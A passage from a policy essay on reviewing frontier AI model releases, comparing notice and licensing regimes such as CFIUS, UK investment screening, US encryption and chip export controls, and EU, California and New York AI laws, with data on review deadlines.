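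SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Both rules depend on how much computing the change takes. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model can take far less than either threshold, and it may matter more than a large update, such as one that improves the model's French.

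Weil and colleagues suggest treating related models differently depending on the duty. A developer with several similar models could file one set of paperwork for all of them, while rules meant to prevent a particular harm might have to cover derivatives and distillations (models trained to imitate another model's outputs). Ball and Ramakrishnan would have developers report major new capabilities at regular intervals, which avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Between reports, developers would disclose any decision likely to produce a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm.

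For a release review, I would require a new filing when a change substantially raises the model's scores on dangerous tasks or weakens the safeguards that the reviewer examined, rather than rely on whether the underlying model is new. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, but Anthropic released them to very different groups because their safeguards differed.

Some models never reach customers. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the best models inside leading companies were about two months ahead of the public ones. Employees use these internal models for AI research and other work, and a spy could steal them. Executive Order 14409 counts its 30-day access period back from a planned release to trusted partners, so a model kept inside the company has no date to count from. The order lets developers ask about models under development, but the institute says it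 is unclear whether that includes government testing. A developer like Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, could remain entirely out of the government's view.

The institute proposes including internal models in the voluntary framework, requiring access to them, or collecting regular reports on their abilities. It would require disclosure of any system that matches or beats the company's own best on the government's benchmarks. Read literally, this rule would make even a developer far behind the frontier report each model that matches or beats its previous best. A simple fix is to require disclosure only when the model also crosses the general threshold. The rule's time limit would also need to start from another event, such as the end of training or the first wide use by staff.

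### A threshold that developers cannot see

Under the 2026 White House order, the NSA Director decides which models are covered, using a classified test of cyber capability. Because the test is classified, a developer cannot work out whether its model is covered. It has to ask, which means telling the government about a model that may turn out not to be covered. Agencies will share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the government decides how much of an explanation developers get.

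Secrecy also makes it easy to change the scope. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, warns that officials could expand or narrow the review without public notice or consultation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

There is already pressure both to widen and to narrow the scope. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba as saying in August, "We want access to all the models". He was describing an ambition, and voluntary access to a model is not the same as designating it as covered. But if the NSA lowered the designation threshold to match that ambition, outsiders would not know.

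Officials have also reportedly left open-weight models out of the framework. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the administration wants American open-source AI to become a leading choice abroad. That trade policy is coherent, but it is unrelated to a model's hacking ability. Weil and colleagues accept that lawmakers may want to exempt open-source developers, provided officials can change the exemption if the models become more dangerous.

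The best argument for secrecy is that it protects the tests. A realistic hacking test might contain vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed, or reveal what the NSA knows how to do. Published questions can end up in training data, which inflates scores, and a developer who knew the exact threshold could try to stay just below it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests that some of the secrecy may be unavoidable. A Semafor columnist compares the framework unfavourably with drug approvals and car safety tests, which are not secret, though he suspects the government does not yet have much to hide.

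None of this justifies hiding which kinds of ability count or how officials decide. De Mooy proposes pairing the secret tests with a public screen, such as a level of computing power or automated hacking ability. She points to export controls, where the government published thresholds for computer performance and encryption but kept its assessment methods classified. A public screen would let a developer predict, before it finished training, whether to expect a review.

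The public screen would have to cover more models than the secret test. Otherwise, a developer could pass the screen, assume it was exempt, and later find it was covered. Some developers would therefore file unnecessarily, which seems acceptable if clearing them takes a few days. The Federation of American Scientists would also bring in independent assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already hold government contracts and don't depend on money from AI companies, although using them would lengthen the review.

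### How CFIUS's reach grew

When CFIUS began in 1975, it could monitor foreign investment but not block it. After the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment in 1988. The amendment let the President block a merger, acquisition or takeover that would give a foreigner control of an American business and threaten national security. President Reagan delegated the reviews to CFIUS.

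Senator James Exon originally wanted to cover threats to "essential commerce" as well. Congress removed the phrase after the Reagan administration objected, but did not define "national security".

Congress expanded the law in stages. In 1992 it required fuller investigations of certain purchases by buyers under foreign government control. In 2006 a company owned by the government of Dubai caused a political uproar by buying the operator of terminals at several American ports. The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 then established the Committee in statute and required it to consider homeland security and critical infrastructure.

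The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 was a much larger expansion. It covered some investments that gave the investor no control, if the business dealt in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It also covered purchases and leases of land near military bases, even if the buyer acquired no business. In 2024, Congress gave the Agriculture Department a seat in farm and food cases.

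Other growth came from officials reading the existing law more broadly, sometimes before Congress acted, so the 2018 law partly codified what CFIUS already did. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. Congress did not create the separate power over land deals until 2018, but the 1988 law applied because Ralls had bought the American companies that owned the projects. Early in 2018, before the new law passed, the Chinese payments company Ant Financial abandoned its purchase of MoneyGram after failing to win CFIUS approval, reportedly mainly because of concern about customers' personal data.

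Presidents have also changed what CFIUS considers without changing which deals it can review. Financier Worldwide describes a 2022 executive order that directed CFIUS to weigh supply chain resilience, technological leadership and sensitive personal data. In January 2025 President Biden blocked the purchase of U.S. Steel by Nippon Steel, a company from an allied country. The statute had not changed when CFIUS reviewed the deal again under President Trump and, as Kirkland & Ellis recount, accepted it with a mitigation agreement.

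### The argument over "national security creep"

Eichensehr and Hwang (2023) named this expansion in *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions*. The two law professors argue that governments are merging economic policy with national security, which makes reviews wider and more frequent and leads parties to renegotiate or lose deals. They quote Biden administration guidance from 2021 that "economic security is national security" and note that the Trump administration made similar statements. Equating the two comes close to restoring the "essential commerce" test that Congress took out in 1988.

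Courts usually defer to the executive on national security because officials have secret information and expertise that judges lack. That reason is much weaker when the government is making ordinary economic policy under a security label, but courts may still defer. Businesses also have to plan for government intervention they cannot predict and decide in their contracts who will pay for it.

*FDI Like You're FDR*, a law review article on CFIUS under the Biden administration, argues that the broad approach costs too much for the small reduction in threats it achieves.

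Defenders reply that CFIUS covers more deals because there are now more ways to cause the same kinds of harm. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *CFIUS* argues that national security risks now take many forms, and supports close review of deals involving infrastructure, sensitive data, healthcare and emerging technologies. When Congress wrote the 1988 law, few companies held detailed records of where millions of people went each day. A foreign intelligence service could use such records to find and blackmail officials.

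I find the reply convincing for personal data and for land beside a military base, where officials can explain how the buyer might do damage, but much less so for a Japanese company buying an American steelmaker.

The number of cases gives the creep argument only mixed support. When Eichensehr and Hwang published *National Security Creep in Cross-Border Investments* (2022), CFIUS had just reviewed a record number of transactions. Kirkland & Ellis counts 440 reviews in 2022 and about a fifth fewer, 347, in 2025. This suggests that wider legal powers need not produce an ever larger workload, though it does not show that the Committee's ambitions shrank, because filings also depend on how many deals companies make.

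Officials running an AI review will face the same choice. Adding a biology test to a cyber test would extend the review to another way of causing mass harm, but using it to protect jobs or influence the political opinions a model expresses would give the review a new purpose.

### How a control on spyware caught security researchers

Careless wording can unintentionally expand a review's scope. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use items to control. In 2013 it added tools connected with "intrusion software" to its control list, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments.

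The members defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that also extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. They controlled products for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

Defensive researchers do many of the same things as spyware makers. To show that a flaw is serious, a researcher may write code that exploits it and send the code to the company that has to fix it. Security firms break into their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. The definition classified software by what it did, regardless of who was using it or why.

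BIS proposed its version in May 2015. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and BIS would have denied licences by default for tools that supported previously unknown exploits. BIS received hundreds of comments, nearly all critical. Companies feared that they would need a licence to discuss a vulnerability with their own engineers abroad, which could delay a repair for weeks while attackers were using the flaw. That year HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because moving vulnerability research across borders was legally difficult.

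The Commerce Department did not adopt the proposal. American officials took the issue back to Wassenaar's members, who in 2017 exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. BIS issued a new rule in 2021, with an exception that let companies send most cybersecurity items to most countries without a licence.

The United States took more than six years to turn its proposal into a workable rule. The mistake did limited damage there because BIS published the text before applying it and the people affected could explain what was wrong. If the government had classified the definition, many of them would not have known they were covered until they asked.

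A test of AI hacking ability has the same difficulty. Finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the user plans to fix it or exploit it, so the models defenders most want will be among the highest scorers. The trigger can reasonably cover these models if coverage leads to a quick examination and does not automatically prevent defenders from using them.

### Devices for holding scope in place

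The most obvious way to limit scope is to write a purpose into the statute. Weil and colleagues suggest wording that would confine future updates to the most advanced models in at least one domain, or to those that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. The choice of wording matters. CFIUS's statute had a purpose from 1988, but "national security" was broad enough to cover personal data and steel, and courts could not review the President's findings. A named harm would be harder to interpret so broadly, especially if someone outside the agency could enforce the limit.

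Sunset dates, on which a power expires unless lawmakers renew it, have a poor record in these two systems. CFIUS's original blocking power lapsed in 1990 with the larger law containing it, but Congress restored it permanently in 1991. The main export control statute expired in 2001, but presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers until Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018. An expiry date does little to limit a power if officials can continue using it under another law.

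BIS has also used temporary classifications. In January 2020 it placed a one-year control on certain software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images, then renewed it at least twice. The deadline made officials reconsider the control but did not end it on schedule. De Mooy proposes linking expiry to the agency's conduct, so that the question would return to Congress if the reviewers repeatedly failed to report on their work. Such a clause would also have to stop officials from continuing the same review under export law.

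Publishing amendments has worked better, though mainly by making growth visible. In 2022 CFIUS examined a Chinese company's purchase of land for a corn mill about 12 miles from Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. It concluded that it had no jurisdiction, partly because the base was not on its published list of sensitive sites. Treasury added the base in 2023, and a 2024 rule extended coverage around more than 60 installations. The list limited the Committee in that case, then grew through rules that anyone could read and comment on. Weil and colleagues would add reviews at predictable intervals by an updater with enough technical expertise. They note that the final version of SB 1047 had no mechanism for updating its thresholds except to adjust for inflation.

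Removing items from a list works best when officials can show that the technology has become ordinary. In 1996 civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia could receive American computers without an individual licence only if the machines performed no more than 7 billion theoretical operations per second. The government raised the limit repeatedly as ordinary machines got faster, reaching 190 billion by 2002. Manufacturers could use measurements to argue for a higher limit, and they had a strong commercial reason to keep doing so.

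The AI Diffusion Rule would have removed some models from coverage automatically as open-weight models improved, because it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The administration dropped the rule before anyone could see whether this worked. The EU AI Act instead lets a developer ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. Weil and colleagues suggest exempting a model that has been in use for months without materially contributing to the risk that justified covering it. Officials would struggle to apply that test to open-weight models because they cannot see what people do with the copies.

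## Requiring notice without requiring approval

The lightest duty a government can place on the developer of a covered model is to report the release. Under a loosely drafted rule, the developer could comply by writing only that it will launch a new model in March and considers it safe.

### What to file, and when

A useful notice lets an official decide within a day or two whether a release needs a closer look. The official needs to know what has changed since the developer's last model, who will get the new one, and whether they will use it on the developer's computers or receive the weights. The notice should also give the model's scores on dangerous tasks, explain how the developer ran the tests, and describe the safeguards and any known ways around them.

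The notice should also name an engineer who can answer questions and an executive who can postpone the launch. In June 2026, people close to Anthropic and to the government gave incompatible accounts of the two sides' calls about Fable 5. With named contacts and a written exchange, outsiders could at least have found out which account was right.

The filing can stay short if officials have the right to ask for more. BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, the US rule on exporting encryption products, requires exporters of the more sensitive products to answer a technical questionnaire. BIS can ask further questions at any time, even after exports have begun. An exporter that doesn't answer within 14 days can lose its permission to export, although BIS may allow another 14 days. Officials reviewing AI models would need a similar right, since users often discover what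 a model can do only after launch.

If notice is due when training begins, a developer can report how much computing power it plans to use, but not what the model will be able to do. If it is due the day before launch, the developer can report full test results, but officials have no time to check them. Two filings would help, with a few lines due when the developer commits to a large training run and a full notice due after it has tested the finished model. The full notice should come before anyone outside the company gets access, which is also when the voluntary 30-day window in the 2026 executive order ends.

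Officials could respond to a notice by returning it as incomplete, asking questions, asking to test the model, alerting an agency with stronger powers, or doing nothing. The rule should list the permitted responses and say whether the developer may launch after each one. Otherwise a developer that hears nothing for two weeks won't know whether officials are satisfied or haven't read the notice.

### What a short form can settle

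In 2025, CFIUS assessed 140 declarations, a short form of filing. It cleared 92, asked for a full notice in 36 cases, and reached no conclusion in 11. The parties withdrew one. The law required 51 of the 140 filings, so most were voluntary.

CFIUS therefore settled about two-thirds of the cases with the short form and could concentrate on the rest. But it can't attach conditions when it clears a deal on the short form. If a deal would be safe as long as the buyer kept some data in the United States, CFIUS has to ask for a full notice before it can get that promise in a mitigation agreement. All 15 deals filed in 2025 that CFIUS cleared with mitigation had gone through a full notice.

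The parties also choose which form to use, and they presumably file the shorter one, a declaration, for deals they expect to be easy. Japanese investors filed 18 declarations in 2025, French investors 14 and Chinese investors five. If every investor had to start with a declaration, CFIUS would probably clear a smaller share of them.

CFIUS's record suggests that officials can become more decisive with practice. In 2019, when only some kinds of deal qualified for the short form, it failed to reach a conclusion on 32 of 94 declarations, or about a third. By 2025 that share had fallen to 8%. But the share it cleared fell from 78% in 2024 to 66% in 2025, possibly because the deals were harder or officials were more cautious.

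An inconclusive response is tempting for officials because it lets them avoid both delaying a harmless deal and approving a dangerous one. A developer that received one could launch its model and still be ordered to withdraw it. An AI rule could require officials who give this response to name the missing information, so that the developer can supply it.

For AI, the short form would suit a release that differs little from one officials have already examined, or a model clearly weaker than those already on sale. With a short form, OpenAI could have filed test results for the two cheaper versions of GPT-5.6 separately and perhaps released them sooner.

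The form could be even shorter if officials already had information about the company. In 2025 the Treasury began a pilot programme that collects detailed information from foreign investors before they have a deal to file. A frontier developer could likewise describe its security, testing methods and ownership once a year, so that each notice would only have to cover the model itself.

### Finding releases that nobody reported

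A duty to notify also requires someone to look for people who ignore it. CFIUS searches commercial databases, news reports and classified intelligence for unfiled deals, and it receives referrals from other agencies and tips from the public. Some parties report themselves.

In 2025 CFIUS investigated 90 of the thousands of possible unfiled deals before the Treasury opened its 62 official inquiries. CFIUS requested a filing in nine cases, and in two others the parties filed after officials contacted them but before a formal request, for a total of 11 filings.

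Most parties to the other deals had probably broken no rule, because most CFIUS filing is voluntary. In 2025 the Committee formally found only two failures to make a compulsory filing. Eleven extra filings are few compared with the 347 declarations and notices it handled that year, but CFIUS describes the cases that reach it this way as among the most complex it considers. A reviewer that relied on voluntary filers would therefore miss some of the hardest cases.

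A reviewer of AI models would find public launches easily, since developers advertise them. It would have more trouble finding a model sold privately to a few customers, weights uploaded under a false name, or a system used only inside the company that built it. Cloud providers and chip sellers know who has bought enough computing power to train a frontier model, and employees know what their company has built. The reviewer would need a legal right to get this information from the suppliers and a safe way for employees to report.

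### Britain's notification rule is partly a licensing rule

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, which took effect in January 2022, requires buyers to notify the government of certain acquisitions in 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI. The UK government's *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition* explains that a deal completed without approval is legally void and that the buyer may face civil or criminal penalties. The statute calls this notification, but it is a licensing rule because it requires approval. Anyone who borrows its wording for an AI bill should check whether the bill would require approval or only notice.

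Outside the 17 areas, filing is voluntary. Once the government learns of an unreported deal, it has six months to call it in, according to *National Security Meets Investment*, a guide by the law firm Katten. CFIUS has no such limit. The British limit gives the buyer some certainty, but a buyer can't use up the six months by keeping the deal secret.

In the year to 31 March 2026, the government received 1,324 notifications, of which 1,135 were mandatory, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), another law firm's summary of the official figures. It reviewed 1,220 notified deals and called in 54 of them for closer scrutiny, along with six that nobody had notified. It issued nine final orders, eight allowing the deal on conditions and one blocking it.

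The law firm Clifford Chance traces five of the nine orders to notified deals, while A&O Shearman's *Business as usual* puts the number at six. On either count, fewer than one in 200 notified deals ended in an order.

A low rate doesn't prove that the system is wasteful, because screening exists to find rare cases and some buyers may never propose a deal they expect the government to refuse. The trend is harder to defend. Notifications, all of which officials have to read, rose by 46% in two years without a steady increase in final orders, which went from 15 to 5 to 17 to 9 over the Act's last four reporting years.

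A&O Shearman mentions concerns that the definition of the AI sector, in particular, covers too many deals. The government plans to revise several definitions and exempt some reorganisations within a corporate group. A body reviewing frontier AI could avoid some of these problems by deciding at the start which kinds of filing it will stop requiring if they never lead to further action.

Enforcement has been gentle. Officials identified 42 possible cases of buyers completing a deal without the required approval. They fined nobody, although the maximum fine is £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and asked for assurances that it wouldn't happen again. Leniency makes sense for a company that misread a complicated definition, and it encourages others to come forward. But not all late filers are harmless. Two of the nine final orders concerned deals that the parties reported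 only after completing them, a large share for a group that made only 42 applications during the year.

### How encryption moved from licences to notice

The United States government gave up its veto over encryption exports in stages. In December 1996 it moved commercial encryption from its list of munitions to the Commerce Department's dual-use list, but exporters still needed a licence for every destination except Canada. Officials worried that foreign governments and criminals would use encryption to hide their communications from American intelligence and police, while software companies expected to lose sales to foreign competitors who faced no such rule.

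The big change came in January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, issued *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). The rule let a company submit a product for technical review and sell it to any non-government buyer 30 days later unless the agency objected. Most sales to foreign governments still required a licence. Companies that published source code for anyone to use without a fee needed no review. They only had to email the agency a copy or a web address by the time they published, which the agency estimated would take five minutes.

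The agency wrote that it would use its review to classify products, "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction". But it kept the right to suspend a company's eligibility if the company withheld information or the review was "not proceeding in an appropriate fashion", a phrase that could cover almost anything. The important difference for the exporter was that the sale now went ahead if an official did nothing.

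That October, a second set of *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) from the same agency loosened the rule again by removing the 30-day wait for sales to European Union members and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia.

In 2010 BIS stopped reviewing many encryption products one by one. Its *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) let a company register once, export its less sensitive products immediately, and send BIS a list of them each year. BIS compared this to a bulk licence for everything the company made. In 2021 it dropped the annual list for many mass-market products, according to *Spring Cleaning* (2021), a note by the law firm Goodwin. It also stopped requiring emails about public source code, except for code that used non-standard cryptography, as Thompson Hine's *BIS Eliminates Most Mass Market Encryption Reporting Obligations* explains. Non-standard cryptography broadly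 means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted.

The government never applied the lightest treatment to every product. Exporters of certain network equipment, code-breaking tools and software that can attack computer networks still have to file a request and, for many destinations, wait 30 days. Selling the attack software to a government outside a list of close allies requires a licence. The requests also go to a coordinator at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters. American intelligence therefore continued to learn how sensitive products worked after the government gave up its routine veto over most sales.

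The rules on updating encryption products would also suit AI. In 2000 a company that wanted to strengthen an approved product with longer keys had to send a letter in which a corporate official certified that nothing else about the encryption had changed. Today a company must file again if it changes the encryption or another feature that affects eligibility, but not for patches, name changes or ordinary upgrades. An AI developer could certify that an update hadn't raised the model's scores on dangerous tasks or weakened its safeguards. Officials could check a sample of the certificates and penalise false ones.

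This history supports relaxing a veto one category at a time, starting with products already in common use, while keeping the power to ask questions and withdraw permission. It doesn't show that every step was safe. BIS justified the 2010 changes partly by the need to keep American encryption products competitive, and the public can't see what intelligence the government lost.

A company can make small improvements to an encryption product for decades without creating a new kind of danger, but each generation of frontier models may be able to do things the last could not. A reviewer could reduce the requirement for last year's abilities to notice alone and still require a wait for new ones.

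### The notification exception for chips

BIS applied a similar idea to advanced computer chips in 2023. Its licence exception, now called Notified Advanced Computing, covers some chips that are less powerful than the best or not designed for data centres. The exporter notifies BIS and waits up to 25 days, during which BIS may tell it to apply for a licence. If the exporter hasn't heard from BIS, it learns through an online system on the 25th day whether it may use the exception.

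This is stricter than the encryption rule. An encryption exporter may go ahead after 30 days without a response, but a chip exporter cannot ship until it has a confirmation number to put in its export filing. The procedure is called a notification, but it works like a quick licensing decision. A drafter who wants true notify-and-wait should say that the developer may proceed when the period ends, without a number, letter or other sign of consent.

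BIS soon limited the notice requirement to the destinations that concerned it most. *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)*, a bulletin for exporters, describes how BIS split the exception in two. One still required notice and applied to exports to Macau, to countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and to companies based in any of these places. The other covered the remaining eligible exports, which no longer required notice.

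More recently, chip policy has moved back towards licensing. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also restricts exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) says some of the changes took the industry by surprise.

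So a government can raise a requirement again after lowering it, at least for physical goods that it can still stop at the border. The November rule also requires some buyers to get a licence for a chip that others need only report. An AI rule could likewise require only a report from developers with good records, although officials would then have to explain how a developer qualifies.

### What AI laws require so far

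AI laws already contain several distinct disclosure duties, which people often conflate. A notice before release gives officials time to act. A published report informs customers, researchers and rivals, but it has to leave out anything that would help an attacker, and it may appear on launch day. An incident report arrives after something has gone wrong. The European, Californian and New York laws rely mostly on published reports and incident reports.

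| Law | Notice to government before release | Publication | Incident reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that the model will meet it | Summary of training content | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | None for a release; large developers send periodic summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework, and a report by the time of release | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | In force since January 2026 |
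| New York's RAISE Act | None for a release | Safety framework | Within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring notice before release. A developer must tell the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the test for "systemic risk", usually by crossing the law's threshold for training compute. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so many will know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The developer may argue in the same filing that its model doesn't pose such risks.

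Training rather than release triggers this notice, and a developer that has notified the Commission can launch without a waiting period, provided it meets its other duties, such as testing the model and reducing the risks. Developers that signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice in 2025 also promised a detailed report on each model's risks, generally by the time the model goes on the European market. That report contains most of what a reviewer would want in a release notice, but it can arrive on the day of the launch.

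Besides receiving notice, the Commission can demand documents, test the model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In effect, the EU combines notification with a power to block the model once it is on the market.

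California's SB 53 doesn't require advance notice. A developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model, so the state may learn about the launch when the public does. The largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The state's Office of Emergency Services also receives incident reports and summaries about internal use, which give officials some view of models that customers never see. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law doesn't let the state stop a release. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

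The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's and created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

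Most other countries have weaker arrangements. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks by the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, a duty less demanding for developers than giving notice before release.

### Whether notice without power changes anything

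Critics of notification argue that it changes nothing, because officials can read about a danger in the developer's filing but have no power to stop the launch. In their view, the filing serves only as proof afterwards that the government knew about the danger.

The encryption record gives this objection some support. For 21 years, people who published encryption source code emailed the government, which did not have to review or decide anything. BIS then stopped requiring most of the emails. If they had been important to its work, it would probably have kept requiring them. CFIUS before 1988 is a similar case, since it took political pressure to end Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild.

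Supporters reply that notices build an agency's knowledge. An official who has read 20 filings can tell when the next one is missing a test that every other developer ran. Regular filings also help the agency decide which skills to hire for and give its testers time to prepare. The duty to notify may improve the developer's work too, since an executive who must sign a description of the model's dangerous abilities has a reason to ask whether anyone has measured them.

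They also argue that notice lets officials use other powers quickly. CFIUS and the British government both moved some filings into closer review, but the people who filed knew that the government could impose conditions or block the deal. These cases are good evidence for notice backed by such powers, but they provide little evidence about notice alone.

The Fable 5 case is a harder test because officials had both weeks of early access and the power to act. Yet early access did not reveal the problem that Amazon's researchers found or prepare officials to judge its severity. A notification rule should therefore specify who receives the test results and which official with the power to act must see them before launch.

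A notice requirement can also let officials delay a release without giving reasons or facing an appeal. A developer that hears an official is worried will often wait even when no law requires it to, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. The rule could require officials to put any request for delay in writing, with the reason and an end date, and to state that the developer may lawfully refuse. Congress or an inspector general could later count the requests and see whether officials had treated some companies more harshly than others.

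The value of a bare notice also depends on how the model is released. If a developer runs the model on its own computers, officials who learn of a danger a week after launch can still ask it to restrict access or use another law to force it to. But a notice that arrives on launch day is almost useless if the developer publishes the weights. A rule that doesn't require approval could let developers launch most hosted models immediately after filing but still make them wait a fixed period before publishing the weights of a model with new dangerous abilities.

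## Setting deadlines the reviewer can keep

A waiting period is useful only if officials can finish their work before it ends. CFIUS generally keeps to its legal time limits, although many parties have to file twice. BIS has a legal limit of 90 days to decide on export licences, but some companies report waiting more than a year.

### CFIUS's limits and results

CFIUS has 30 days to answer a short-form declaration. A full notice starts a 45-day review, after which the Committee can open an investigation of up to 45 more days. In extraordinary circumstances it can extend the investigation once, by 15 days, as it did for eight of the 207 notices filed in 2025. If it refers the case to the President, the President has 15 days to decide. A notice can therefore take up to 105 days, or 120 with the extension.

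In 2025, CFIUS took an average of 30.1 days to answer declarations. Notices that closed during the review stage took an average of 45.4 days, and those that closed during an investigation took 82.8, with a median of 91. Some of these figures slightly exceed the limits because a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday moves to the next working day.

The averages for declarations and reviews almost equal the legal maximum, so officials can have finished very few of them early. Investigations varied more. At least half used the full 90 days, but enough ended sooner to bring the average down. A legislature that sets a 60-day limit should therefore expect most reviews to take 60 days, even if it hopes they will take 20. If it wants quick answers on easy releases, it needs a separate, shorter limit for them. CFIUS's early stages work this way, and the Committee cleared 67% of transactions within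 the first 30 or 45 days, not counting days when the clock was stopped.

### Drafts, second filings and shutdowns

The review period starts only when CFIUS accepts a filing. Parties can first send a draft notice, and in 2025 officials took an average of 5.35 working days to comment on a draft and 3.44 to accept the formal version. Those averages don't include the time the parties spent writing the draft or answering the comments.

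Refiling adds much more time. Parties withdrew 61 of the 207 notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of them, about a quarter of all notices. All but three of the withdrawals came after an investigation had begun. In most cases the Committee had told the parties that the deal posed a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider the Committee's terms.

A new notice brings a new 45-day review and possibly another investigation. If the parties withdraw on day 85 and refile immediately, the case can continue until day 175, but CFIUS counts this as two filings and doesn't add their times together. Both sides can call the extra time voluntary because the parties request the withdrawal and CFIUS approves it, but parties who don't withdraw before the investigation ends risk a referral to the President.

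The law also pauses the Committee's deadlines when Congress fails to fund the government. Three funding lapses, totalling more than 120 days, affected cases filed in 2025. The first ran from 1 October to 12 November 2025, the second lasted four days around the start of February 2026, and the third ran from 14 February to 30 April. The third affected only parts of the Department of Homeland Security, one of the Committee's nine regular members, but it paused the deadlines for every case.

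If CFIUS had accepted a notice on 1 December 2025 and needed the full 90 days, the deadline would have fallen around 20 May 2026. The parties would have waited about 170 days, but the official statistics would show 90.

If the same rule stopped the clock on AI reviews during a government shutdown, a finished model could be left waiting for a budget vote. Congress could instead designate the reviewers as staff who work through a shutdown, or let the clock keep running for releases that the developer can reverse.

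### The 90-day limit on export licences

Under its regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must decide an application, or refer it to the President, within 90 days of registering it. BIS has nine days to check the application and send it to other departments, which have 30 days to make recommendations. An application that nobody disputes should take no more than about 39 days. If the departments disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee must decide within another 14 days. The rest of the 90 days is for appeals: five days to appeal to the advisory committee and 11 for its decision, the same for the review board, and five for a last appeal to the President.

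BIS doesn't count some delays toward the 90-day limit, such as time the applicant spends answering questions, a check on the foreign buyer, or negotiations with another government over how the buyer will use the goods. If BIS returns an application as incomplete, the corrected version starts again at day one. An exporter can therefore wait well over 90 days without BIS breaking the rule.

The average application took 38 days in fiscal 2023. BIS reports averages of 60 days in calendar 2024 and 62 in 2025, when it processed about 30,500 applications despite a 43-day government shutdown. BIS notes that 62 days is well within the 90-day limit, but an undisputed application should take much less time than that, and relatively few cases should need every level of appeal.

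The average also leaves out applications that BIS hasn't decided yet, so officials can make it look better by setting the hardest cases aside. A reviewer of AI models should also publish the number of open cases and how long each has been waiting.

### What exporters report

CSIS, a Washington think tank, surveyed exporters between January and March 2026 and received 31 substantive responses. More than half of those who gave a figure (56%) reported average review times of over 180 days, and a third reported more than 300. Only 22% reported averages within the legal limit. Several respondents said applications to export to China seemed to be waiting at the final stage for policy guidance from BIS's leaders. Some firms had hired lawyers with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application.

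These answers don't describe the typical export licence. About two-thirds of the firms were in the semiconductor industry, nearly all were large, and three industry associations distributed the survey. CSIS acknowledges that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. Firms that named China as a main market reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others, but there were only seven others.

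The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, also had 31 respondents to its own survey in July. Zheng, in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports that 66% had licences pending for at least three months and 31% for one to two years. A majority said comparable licences had taken one to three months before the present administration. Some questions had only 20 or 21 answers, and the council's members apply for many of the most sensitive exports.

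The surveys show that the 90-day limit doesn't protect some of the companies that most need it, though they can't show how many of BIS's 30,500 applications ran late. A frontier AI developer would probably be in the same position as those companies, because its applications would be new, technically difficult and politically sensitive.

### Why licensing slowed down

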